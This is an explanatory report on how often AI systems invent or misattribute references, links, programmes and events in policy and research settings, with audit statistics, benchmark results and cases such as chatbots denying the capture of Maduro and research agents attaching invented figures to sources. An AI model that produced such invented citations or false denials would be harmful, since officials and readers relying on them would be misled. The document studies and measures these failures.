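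None of these projects reports separate error rates for treaties, force structure, procurement or budgets. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026) compares models for military decision support, but it uses general measures of qualities such as truthfulness and safety, not questions about defence policy. A model's score on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence of whether it will give the right name or budget for a missile programme.

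### The Pentagon's own tools

Military staff now use commercial models every day. On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers chatbots to almost its entire workforce. It began with a version of Google's Gemini, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* announced the next two models. Three of the four model families in MilBench are therefore available there, although the versions and settings may differ from those in the benchmark.

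Public accounts of these tools' accuracy come mainly from users. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) draws on interviews with current and former defence personnel, most of whom spoke anonymously, in the first days after GenAI.mil's launch. A reservist had used the tool to help write 60-day training plans and found them acceptable but lacking in doctrinal terms. A corporal praised its help with standard procedures and warned that users must check its output. Neither described an invented programme.

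A defence official told DefenseScoop that the tool drew on stored web pages by default, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". The official preferred older military systems in which staff choose the documents themselves. Users could turn the web pages off, but the official said nobody had trained them to do so. The concern is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of the tool's accuracy, and the article contains no official error figures. The Pentagon office responsible for GenAI.mil did not answer the reporters' detailed questions.

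### What a missing record means

If an outsider cannot find a defence programme in any public record, the programme may be invented, classified, renamed or obscure. The US inventory of federal programmes does not help because it leaves out defence. Secrecy also makes a failed search weaker evidence that the programme was invented, even when the search is careful.

In the earlier example, an empty search of a record that held 95 percent of real programmes cut the probability that a programme exists from 50 percent to about 5 percent. Now suppose that the record holds 95 percent of unclassified programmes, but that one in five real programmes is classified and absent from it. The record then contains only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 percent of real programmes, and the probability after an empty search is

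0.5 × 0.24 / (0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5) ≈ 0.19.

If every real programme of this kind is secret, the search leaves the probability at 50 percent. People outside government don't know the true shares, so they can rarely prove that a model has invented a defence programme.

Secrecy makes a claim harder to disprove without making it more credible. If a model trained on public text correctly describes a secret programme, there is probably a leak or news report that a checker could find, or the model made a lucky guess. But if the model can search classified files, the evidence may be readable only by people with clearance. For everyone else, the possibility that a programme is classified makes the claim unverifiable and does not justify using it.

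Many claims are easier to check because they describe something that should be public. Suppose a model's output includes a claim that the Pentagon published a directive with a certain number. If that directive isn't on the public list, secrecy probably isn't the reason. The records below can reduce the uncertainty about American programmes.

| Public record | What it can confirm | Why a real programme may be missing |
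|---|---|---|
| Budget justifications, which explain the Pentagon's spending requests to Congress | A budget line and the amount requested | The programme is part of a larger line or a classified one |
| Directives and instructions | A policy's number, date and responsible office | Access is restricted, or the policy has a new number |
| Contract notices | The company, date and value of an award | The contract is small, classified or part of an earlier agreement |
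| Audit reports | That auditors examined the programme, and what they found | Auditors never examined it, or the report is restricted |

A checker should search for the programme's earlier names and budget codes as well as the name in the model's answer. Several independent records are better than one, particularly if they agree on the responsible office and the dates.

A web page about a programme or document does not prove that the programme or document exists. LLMpedia's *Joint Publication (United States)* is an encyclopedia article about American joint doctrine that GPT-5 mini wrote without looking anything up. The article warns that it may contain hallucinations, but readers could mistake a copy without the warning for an ordinary reference page.

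Official documents may also contain text from language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael, a Pentagon official, described using AI to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, and outsiders rely on such reports to check claims about defence. If an invented detail got past the reviewers, a later search would seem to confirm it.

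### When a model denies something real

Models can also make the opposite error and deny that a real event happened. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When a journalist at WIRED asked ChatGPT about it hours later, it replied "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also denied the capture. According to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

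WIRED blamed the models' training data cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). They asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT had failed the first time because it didn't search.

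Their explanation is partly convincing, because a system with old training data can still answer correctly if it can look up the news. But much more coverage was available on 5 January than a few hours after the raid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deciding to search. A Perplexity spokesperson gave a different reason for its error, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it. These individual questions don't show how often chatbots deny real events.

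Perplexity's denial also suggested that reports of the capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, which CJR points out could persuade users that someone has deceived them. A model could similarly deny the existence of a defence programme that began after its training data ended. Its denial is therefore poor evidence that the programme was invented, unless the model has searched an up-to-date official record.

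Name changes are harder to judge because the correct answer can depend on which record is consulted. An executive order of 5 September 2025 allowed the US Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War. The headline of the official announcement, *President Trump renames DOD to Department of War* (Olay, 2025), suggests a complete change, but the text describes the new name as "a secondary title". Only Congress can change the legal name, and neither chamber had passed a bill to do so when USAFacts' *Department of Defense or Department of War* was published.

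A model with older training data might say that the United States has no Department of War today. That would be wrong about the name the department now uses for itself, but a checker who consulted only the statute might accept it. A model that said the Department of Defense no longer existed would be wrong about the law, but a checker who consulted only the department's website might accept that answer. An accurate answer would give both names, say which is the legal name, and include the date of the order.

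## How common are references that do not exist?

In an audit of 111 million references in research papers, invented references made up 0.2 to 1.9 percent of the total in August 2025, depending on the collection. The share is much higher when researchers ask models for references directly. Across 26 models without web search, 10 to 98 percent of responses were fabricated. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for government documents.

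Invented references are the best-measured kind of fabrication because a cited paper either exists or does not, and large indexes such as OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar cover most academic work. A failed search for a paper is therefore usually stronger evidence of fabrication than a failed search for a government programme. Reference audits check whether cited works exist, but not whether those works support the claims or whether programmes named in the text exist.

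### Estimating the excess

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked references in 2.5 million papers from four collections, dating from January 2020 to August 2025. Three of the collections hold mainly preprints, which are papers released before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers.

The researchers first searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1 percent of the references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54 percent. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

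A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, since its title may contain an error or the indexes may not cover the journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline. They assumed that unmatched references from that period were ordinary errors, and counted only the later increase as fabrication. In simplified form, if u₀ is the unmatched share in the baseline month, uₜ the share in a later month t, and Rₜ the number of references in that month, then

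excess rate = uₜ − u₀

estimated fabrications = Rₜ × (uₜ − u₀).

Suppose that 0.30 percent of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.69 percent have none now. The increase of 0.39 percentage points suggests that about 57 percent of the unmatched references are probably fabrications, but the method can't show which ones. To test such estimates, Zhao and colleagues had students search by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of four collections. In every collection, the estimated share of fabrications fell within the margin of error of the students' results.

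| Collection | Contents | Estimated rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabrications that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| SSRN | Working papers, mainly in social science and law | 1.91% | 767 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for all of 2025. The number is less precise than it looks. The last four months are a projection that assumes exponential growth, and the estimate for PubMed Central, which contributes almost two thirds of the August total, comes from a 10 percent sample of papers.

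The method depends on ordinary errors staying about as common as they were in 2022. If authors had started citing more obscure journals, for example, the unmatched share would have risen without any fabrication. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing references to the same journals and conferences over time. They also found higher rates in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing. This makes language models the most likely main cause of the increase, although it doesn't prove that a model produced any particular reference.

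Peer review removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. This estimate covers only published papers, so it leaves out any that a journal rejected because of its references. An estimated 78.8 percent of invented references got through moderation on arXiv, whose moderators do not systematically check reference lists.

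### From 17 percent to 0.14 percent

Auditors can also mistake errors in their own software for fabrications. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the main result of its first version after a reader's question led to a re-examination of the data. That version, published in January 2026, had reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any existing work.

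The original software read the references from PDF files. The conversion to plain text often lost the space after a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. The software then treated the DOI and the text after it as one identifier, failed to find it, and recorded the reference as fabricated. It also mistook pieces of tables for references and extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

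For the second version, published in November 2026, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' uploaded source files. None of the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms was a fabrication. An automatic check confirmed that 652 were real works, and 208 did not correspond to any reference in the papers. The new audit found 13 fabrications among 9,012 scholarly references, or 0.14 percent. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the old software had extracted nothing.

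İlter gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 percent. This is probably too narrow because it treats the references as independent, when 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. Without those papers, the rate would be about 0.02 percent. İlter also made the final judgements with help from an AI assistant and without a second human checker.

The correction undermines Zhao and colleagues' estimate less, because subtracting the baseline cancels errors that were equally common before and after 2022. They also took the references for most of the arXiv papers from source files, and reading PDFs instead gave similar lists for the 2,201 papers they compared. Their arXiv rate of 0.39 percent is higher than İlter's 0.14 percent, but İlter studied only 50 papers on one subject and counted a reference only after judging it individually.

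### References made from real parts

Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references. Every element of such a reference is plausible, and some come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that does not exist. One gives the correct arXiv identifier for Self-Refine, a real paper from 2023, but the list of authors is invented and the title has the extra words "with GPT-4". The identifier leads to a real paper on the right subject, so checking only the identifier would seem to confirm the reference.

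Title searches can fail in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues accepted a match if the longer title began with the shorter one, so this reference would probably have passed. It also helps to compare authors, but only if the search finds the real paper first. İlter's automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found the same pattern in research on computing education. They checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. Thirteen were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least some false authors, so a search by title alone would miss them. One of these gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but attributed it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. The split between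 the two types partly reflects the selection method, since Denny and colleagues deliberately chose references whose authors did not match the official record.

These mixed references also make the counts harder to compare. If a reference has a real title and a working DOI, the cited document exists and only its description is false. This report calls that a hallucination but not a fabricated document. Denny and colleagues counted such cases, whereas İlter classed four references to identifiable works with altered titles or names as errors in the details.

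An entry in an index does not prove that a paper exists either. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report in *HalluCitation Matters* that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 conference paper on attacks against language models. Other authors had already cited it. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by accepting a reference known only from other papers' citations if at least three records mentioned it.

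### Counting papers instead of references

Most other audits report the share of papers with at least one invented reference, which is usually much higher than the share of references that are invented. If each of a paper's 40 references had a 0.1 percent chance of being invented, about 4 percent of papers would contain at least one. The real share would be lower because invented references tend to cluster in the same papers.

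Sakai and colleagues studied 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, checked papers from major machine learning and computer security conferences, and counted both references to non-existent works and references with largely wrong author lists. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports on an audit in The Lancet, in which Topaz and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers.

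*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports an analysis that the journal Nature also commissioned. The company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, and Nature's journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious ones by hand. They found that 65 contained at least one invalid reference and 22 contained only genuine references. They could not decide about the other 13.

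| Audit | Papers | Share with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language technology conferences | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | The main US computing education conference | 2.3% in 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers | About 1.6% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | About 5% in 2025, counting only papers with two or more |
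| Topaz and colleagues, reported by Retraction Watch | Biomedical papers | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

Naddaf and Quill extrapolate from the 65 publications to estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 contain invented references. Their estimate assumes that five large publishers are typical of the rest. It may be too low, because a few hundred other publications in the sample had some risk of invented references and nobody checked them by hand.

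Topaz and colleagues' biomedical figures are surprisingly low. In each of Zhao and colleagues' collections, including PubMed Central, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by at least 2 percentage points, about ten times Topaz and colleagues' figure for 2025. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. They therefore missed any invented reference that had neither. Still, all the audits that compare years found an increase, so the increase is more certain than the rate itself.

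### When someone asks a model for references

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested the unchecked output of models without web search. The share of fabricated responses ranged from 10.2 to 98.4 percent. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3 percent, and only 31.8 percent of responses were correct in every detail.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it gave a reference only about half the time. If 10.2 percent of all its responses were fabrications, then roughly a fifth of the references it gave did not exist. Abstention still helped, because a missing reference is less harmful than an invented one.

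Older studies found a similarly wide range. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a comparison that found rates from 14 to 95 percent across 13 models, and adds that models with web search also invent references. Newer models may give users more invented references per answer. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen without internet access and found that those from 2026 cited far more sources than those from 2025. One proposed explanation is that developers now train models to search for sources and cite them, and the models keep citing when they can't search.

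Published papers have much lower rates for two reasons. Authors find many references without a model, and they and their editors remove some of the inventions. Let s be the share of references that authors take from models, f the share of those that are invented, and k the share of inventions that nobody removes. The published rate is then approximately

s × f × k.

If authors take 10 percent of their references from models and 35 percent of those are invented, a published rate of 0.39 percent would mean that about 11 percent of the invented references reached publication. If authors took only 2 percent from models, more than half would have reached publication. A low published rate can therefore result from careful checking or from little use of models. Both calculations are only illustrations, because nobody knows what share of their references authors take from models.

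The rates of nonexistent references in published papers understate the risk for somebody who asks a chatbot about a policy, because that person sees the answer before anyone has filtered it. But the rates from direct requests may be too high, because the tests demand references and usually switch off web search.

### Can these rates be applied to policy documents?

Zhao and colleagues expect invented references to be more common in government reports than in science, because government has no comparable index to check them against, but they did not measure this. They collected academic papers and used a language model to sort the references, instructing it to class government and industry reports as non-academic, which excluded those reports from the analysis. Their rates therefore cover neither the references in government reports nor the references to such reports in academic papers. They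 also left out the 18.2 percent of references that had no explicit title.

The lack of an index is a good reason to expect invented references in policy documents to be harder to find and less likely to be corrected. It is a weaker reason to expect more of them, because their number also depends on how often officials use models to draft reports and how well they check the results. Some reports go through several rounds of internal review, which most preprints do not.

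The high rate on SSRN gives the prediction some support, because economics and law are closer to government policy than physics or biology. But the SSRN authors who cited invented works had published 73 percent less than comparable authors before 2023, and they may have little in common with experienced officials. Journalists have found invented references in individual government reports, but these cases do not show how common such references are.

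The rate would be hard to measure because policy documents often cite grey literature (reports, evaluations, memos and web pages from outside academic publishing), which indexes cover poorly. İlter's re-audit shows this problem even in a field where most sources are academic. After a second automatic search, 138 references were still classed as not found, but manual checking showed that only seven were fabricated. Another 57 were grey literature, 56 were real academic works, and the rest were mostly damaged entries. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) also notes that a real but poorly indexed reference can get the same score as an invented one.

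Official reports are also hard to match because people cite them in different ways. Denny and colleagues found one curriculum report listed under "CC Taskforce" in one paper and under four named authors in another. Someone citing a government evaluation could name the department, the minister or the consultants who wrote it.

Existing tools for checking references produce many false alarms, even on scholarly documents. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, of which 71 were correct and 33 were invented or had other serious problems. The tools flagged 20 to 53 of the correct references and missed 1 to 15 of the problematic ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, notes that the machine learning conference ICLR also reported a significant false-positive rate when it screened its 2026 submissions.

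False alarms matter more when inventions are rare. The tool with the fewest false alarms wrongly flagged 28 percent of the correct references and caught 55 percent of the problematic ones. If it performed the same way on 1,000 references, four of them invented, it would catch about two of the four and raise about 280 false alarms. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues developed and used for their own audit, wrongly flagged about half of the correct references in this test. Their audit found rates below 1 percent for most conferences, so their stricter definition and extra web searches must have removed most false alarms, though not necessarily all.

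Researchers could in principle estimate a baseline for government reports by comparing those from before and after November 2022, but a high rate of ordinary failures would make a small increase hard to detect. If 0.3 percent of the earlier references had no match, about 2,500 references from each period would be enough for an increase of 0.4 percentage points to be twice its standard error. If grey literature raised the baseline to 20 percent, the same test would need about 80,000 from each period. Older reports would also cite more pages that have since disappeared, which would raise the baseline and could hide a real increase in fabrication.

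## Do the sources an AI system links to support what it says?

The sources that AI systems link to often do not support what the systems say. In 2025, journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of AI assistants' answers to news questions. In a biomedical test, 11 to 16 percent of the real papers that models cited did not support the claim they were cited for. Links to pages that apparently never existed are less common, at 3 to 13 percent for ten systems with web search. None of these tests consisted only of policy questions, but the news test comes closest, with questions about tariffs, NATO and EU membership.

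The rate for nonexistent pages measures whether cited sources exist, and the biomedical rate measures whether sources support the claims that cite them. Policy answers can fail in both ways. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), produced for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collects examples from the news test. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked ChatGPT whether Türkiye was in the EU, the answer linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". There is no such article and no official EU policy of that name. This is one of the few documented cases in which a false link came with an invented policy.

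The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked Gemini how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Gemini answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", and cited a White House page, but the page describes the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. The link works and leads to an official page on the right subject, so readers would find the error only by reading the page.

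An answer can cite its source accurately and still be wrong because the source is out of date. In response to a question about NATO, Copilot said the alliance had 30 members, left out Sweden, and accurately cited a CBC article from 2023. By the time Copilot answered, Sweden had joined, bringing the total to 32.

### Telling dead links from invented ones

A link may be broken because the page has disappeared or because the model made up the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch use the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to tell these cases apart.

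Their software requests each address and records it as unreachable if the server returns an error or does not respond. It makes an exception for one error code that usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. It then looks up each unreachable address in the archive. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is stale. If there is no copy, the software counts the link as invented. The rates are therefore related by

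invented = unreachable − stale.

The main comparison is between ten systems' answers to the 100 research questions in DRBench, a benchmark in Chinese and English that covers finance, science and technology. Two of the systems are deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. The other eight are search-augmented models, which answer after a simpler search.

| System | Links | Unreachable | Stale | Invented |
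|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
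| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for search-augmented models. This difference depends heavily on Google's agent, which produced 73 percent of the links in the deep research group. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search-augmented models. The same Gemini model invented far more links as an agent than with simple search, so extra steps may have caused errors in Google's system. But the results do not show that deep research agents in general invent more links.

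Long reports also contain more links. Google's agent averaged 113 links per question, so a typical report would have contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent averaged 41, of which one or two were invented. All of these systems are from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may invent links at different rates.

The four GPT models with search gave about 110 unreachable links together, and the archive had no copy of any of them (the zeros in the table). A system that takes its links from real search results should sometimes cite a page that has since disappeared but that the archive had saved. Rao and colleagues think these models may have invented some addresses without using their search results, although they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm this.

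The archive is incomplete, so the method counts a real page as invented if the page disappeared before anyone saved it. This could easily happen to a consultation paper that a ministry published briefly and then removed. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but this error raises the rate of invented links. The opposite error occurs because some websites return an ordinary page for any address, which makes an invented link look live.

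### Links on military and legal subjects

Rao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Of 168,021 links, 8.2 percent were unreachable. For questions on the military and law enforcement, the rate was 8.3 percent overall, with 3.9 percent for Gemini, 6.3 percent for Claude and 10.7 percent for GPT-5.1.

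The published table lists only the ten fields with the highest rates and the five with the lowest. Law and political science are in neither group, so their rates should lie between 6.2 percent (economics) and 8.3 percent. Across all fields, rates ranged from 5.4 percent for business to 11.4 percent for theology.

These figures count both stale and invented links, so they are not fabrication rates. The researchers also took the links from the sources each company's search tool returned, which may include pages the model never cited. The rates are probably a better measure of how many dead pages the search tools return than of how often a model makes up a military source.

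### Letting models check their own links

To reduce the number of broken links, Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a program that labels links as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They gave it to the same three models for 435 of the ExpertQA questions, so that the models could check their links while preparing an answer and replace any that failed.

The share of unreachable links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude. In a separate breakdown, 0.6 percent of GPT-5.1's links were dead and another 1.8 percent were probably invented. This total is higher, possibly because the breakdown covers every link a model proposed, including any it later replaced.

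The program also could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the links, often because sites blocked it or required payment. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links from the earlier test in a real browser and found that 11 percent were dead. If the shares for each model were similar after correction, another 1.4 to 2.2 percent of all links would be dead. The true rate of broken links is therefore probably above 1 percent but well below the original rates.

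In a preliminary test, GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, called the link-checking program urlhealth but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. About 7.5 percent of the links in its final answers were still broken, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of checking.

Even a perfect result would show only that the links worked. If a model had replaced a broken link with a live page about something else, this would have counted as a success.

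### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checks whether the sources that models cite exist and whether they support the models' claims. The benchmark contains 12,553 unsolved questions from biomedical research. Three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, could search ten scientific databases for up to ten rounds before answering. Jeong then audited 4,863 of their citations, most of which gave the identification number of a paper or clinical trial.

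Only about 35 of the numbers, or 0.7 percent, did not exist. Jeong's first attempt gave a rate more than ten times too high because the software counted records as missing when busy databases temporarily refused its requests. The low rate makes sense because the models could copy numbers from their search results. Most of the numbers that GLM-5.1 invented were trial numbers it had produced from memory. A fixed collection of sources can also keep invented citations rare. *BizSage* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports none for a business research system built on such a collection.

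GLM-5.1 read the title and abstract of each real paper and judged whether they supported the claim. It judged that 15.9 percent of 4,649 citations pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the rate at 10.6 percent. One answer named the right trial and gave the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine as about 91 percent, which is roughly correct, but the reference number it cited led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

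The judges counted a paper as wrong only if it gave no support. Jeong's table shows that 37.4 percent of the citations fully supported their claims and 46.7 percent partly did. But Jeong gives the partial share as 28.1 percent elsewhere in the text, so this split is less certain than the wrong-paper rate. For an official checking a budget figure, partial support may be no better than none, because a page can confirm that a programme exists without giving its cost.

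The judges may also have been too strict. Non-experts who checked a sample found fewer wrong papers than the model judge did, and their agreement with it was weak to moderate. Reading only abstracts does not seem to have been the main problem, since a check of 149 full papers gave a rate of 16.1 percent.

Jeong also had a model write reference answers to the questions. Nearly all of the papers cited in these answers existed, but about 74 percent of those sampled did not support the claims they were cited for. A benchmark that used such answers as its standard would have rewarded models for repeating bad citations.

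A real source can end up attached to the wrong claim when a model answers from memory and looks for a citation afterwards. Rao and colleagues describe research by Wallat and colleagues, who found that up to 57 percent of citations in answers from retrieval systems may have been added this way. Such a citation may still support the claim, even though the model did not get the claim from it. Models with search tools also don't always use them. On a harder set of Jeong's questions, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 gave more than 60 percent of their answers without searching.

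### News questions about governments

The 31 percent figure for news comes from EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers, partly on whether the sources supported the claims.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average across the four was 31 percent, or about 18 percent without Gemini. The problems counted included answers with no sources and answers that credited a broadcaster without linking to it, so the 31 percent is not a rate of unsupported citations.

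The prompts may have made such problems more common, because they asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and a broadcaster may have published little on topics such as another country's trade policy. The journalists knew their own organisations' articles well, which helped them spot errors. They also had an interest in the outcome, since their employers want more control over how AI companies use their work.

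Questions about changing policies were among the hardest. 46 percent of the answers about how Trump calculated the tariffs had significant problems other than sourcing, as did 46 percent of those about why the United States bombed Yemen. The figure was 18 percent for whether Türkiye is in the EU, a question that has had the same answer for decades.

Some of the errors concerned rules that people might act on. ChatGPT described bird flu prevention zones in "regions like Shropshire and parts of Dorset" where owners had to keep poultry indoors. Prevention zones covered all of England, Scotland and Wales, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors. ChatGPT cited a BBC article that did not contain the claim.

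Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent. The comparison is rough because the BBC used some paid versions in the first round and only free ones in the second. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, which describe the assistants as they were in May and June 2025.

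### Where errors enter a research agent

Rao and colleagues summarise results from two benchmarks of deep research agents that include citation scores. On DRBench, citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. DRACO has 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity in ten fields, including law and medicine, and the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The two scales are not directly comparable, and neither benchmark focuses on government policy.

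Rao and colleagues point out that DRBench's accuracy score assumes that the cited pages can be opened. Let u be the share of links that are unreachable and a the share of the remaining links that support their claims. The share that both work and support the claim is then

(1 − u) × a.

If DRBench's 78 percent applies only to pages that open, OpenAI's overall rate would fall to about 70 percent after counting the 10.1 percent of its links that are unreachable.

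These scores do not show how an unsupported sentence got into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such sentences through three open-source systems, using 20 tasks from DRBench. These systems divide the work among several models. A searcher collects and summarises pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, also has a planner that prepares the outline.

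Hirsch and colleagues distinguish four errors that can occur when one model passes material to another. The examples in the table are invented and are about a government training fund.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes contain no cost for the fund, but the report gives one |
| Reliance on uncited material | The notes give the number of trainees without a source, and the report repeats it |
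| Missing citation | The notes cite a source for the fund's opening date, but the report drops the link |
| Incomplete citation | A sentence combines facts from a ministry and an auditor but cites only the ministry |

The method traces an error by comparing a faulty sentence in the report with the material the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator introduced the error, the search stops. Otherwise, the method repeats the test on the model that supplied the passage.

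In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports, the researcher 14.8 percent and the planner none. But when Hirsch and colleagues sampled each model's output separately, they found mistakes in 70.8 percent of the researcher's sentences and only 30.9 percent of the orchestrator's. Many of the researcher's faulty notes never reach the final report. The tracing method is also biased towards attributing errors to the orchestrator, because it stops at the first error it finds and can miss an earlier one in the same sentence.

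Citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that had one supporting them, was 58.7 percent for AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. About 70 percent of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, so the information may have been correct and sourced at an earlier stage. In TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to sources that did not contain them. TrajectoryKit still ranked third among open-source systems on DRBench's main leaderboard, so a high score for report quality is a poor guide to whether a report's figures are supported.

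Summaries of single documents were the most reliable material, with mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of sentences. When AI-Q's searcher summarised several documents at once, 62 percent of sentences had mistakes. An agent writing about a government programme would usually have to combine several documents, such as a budget, an announcement and an audit.

The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 mini judged the sentences, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 76 percent of 50 cases. Hirsch and colleagues also tried two changes to AI-Q on a larger set of 50 tasks. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. In the other, they gave it original passages instead of the researcher's notes. Each change raised citation recall, the share of sentences needing a supporting citation that had one, from 64.5 to about 70 percent, with a standard error of roughly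 4 percentage points on each figure.

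## What has happened when invented material reached official documents?

Invented material has reached a police risk assessment, consultants' reports, a draft national policy and the funding rules of a US government department. Journalists, academics and opposing lawyers found most of it, usually after publication. The consequences ranged from corrected footnotes to the departure of a chief constable. Most known cases involve invented studies, but a few involve invented events, such as a football match or a corporate scandal. These are closer to invented government programmes, because the claim itself is false, not just the source given for it.

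### A football match that never took place

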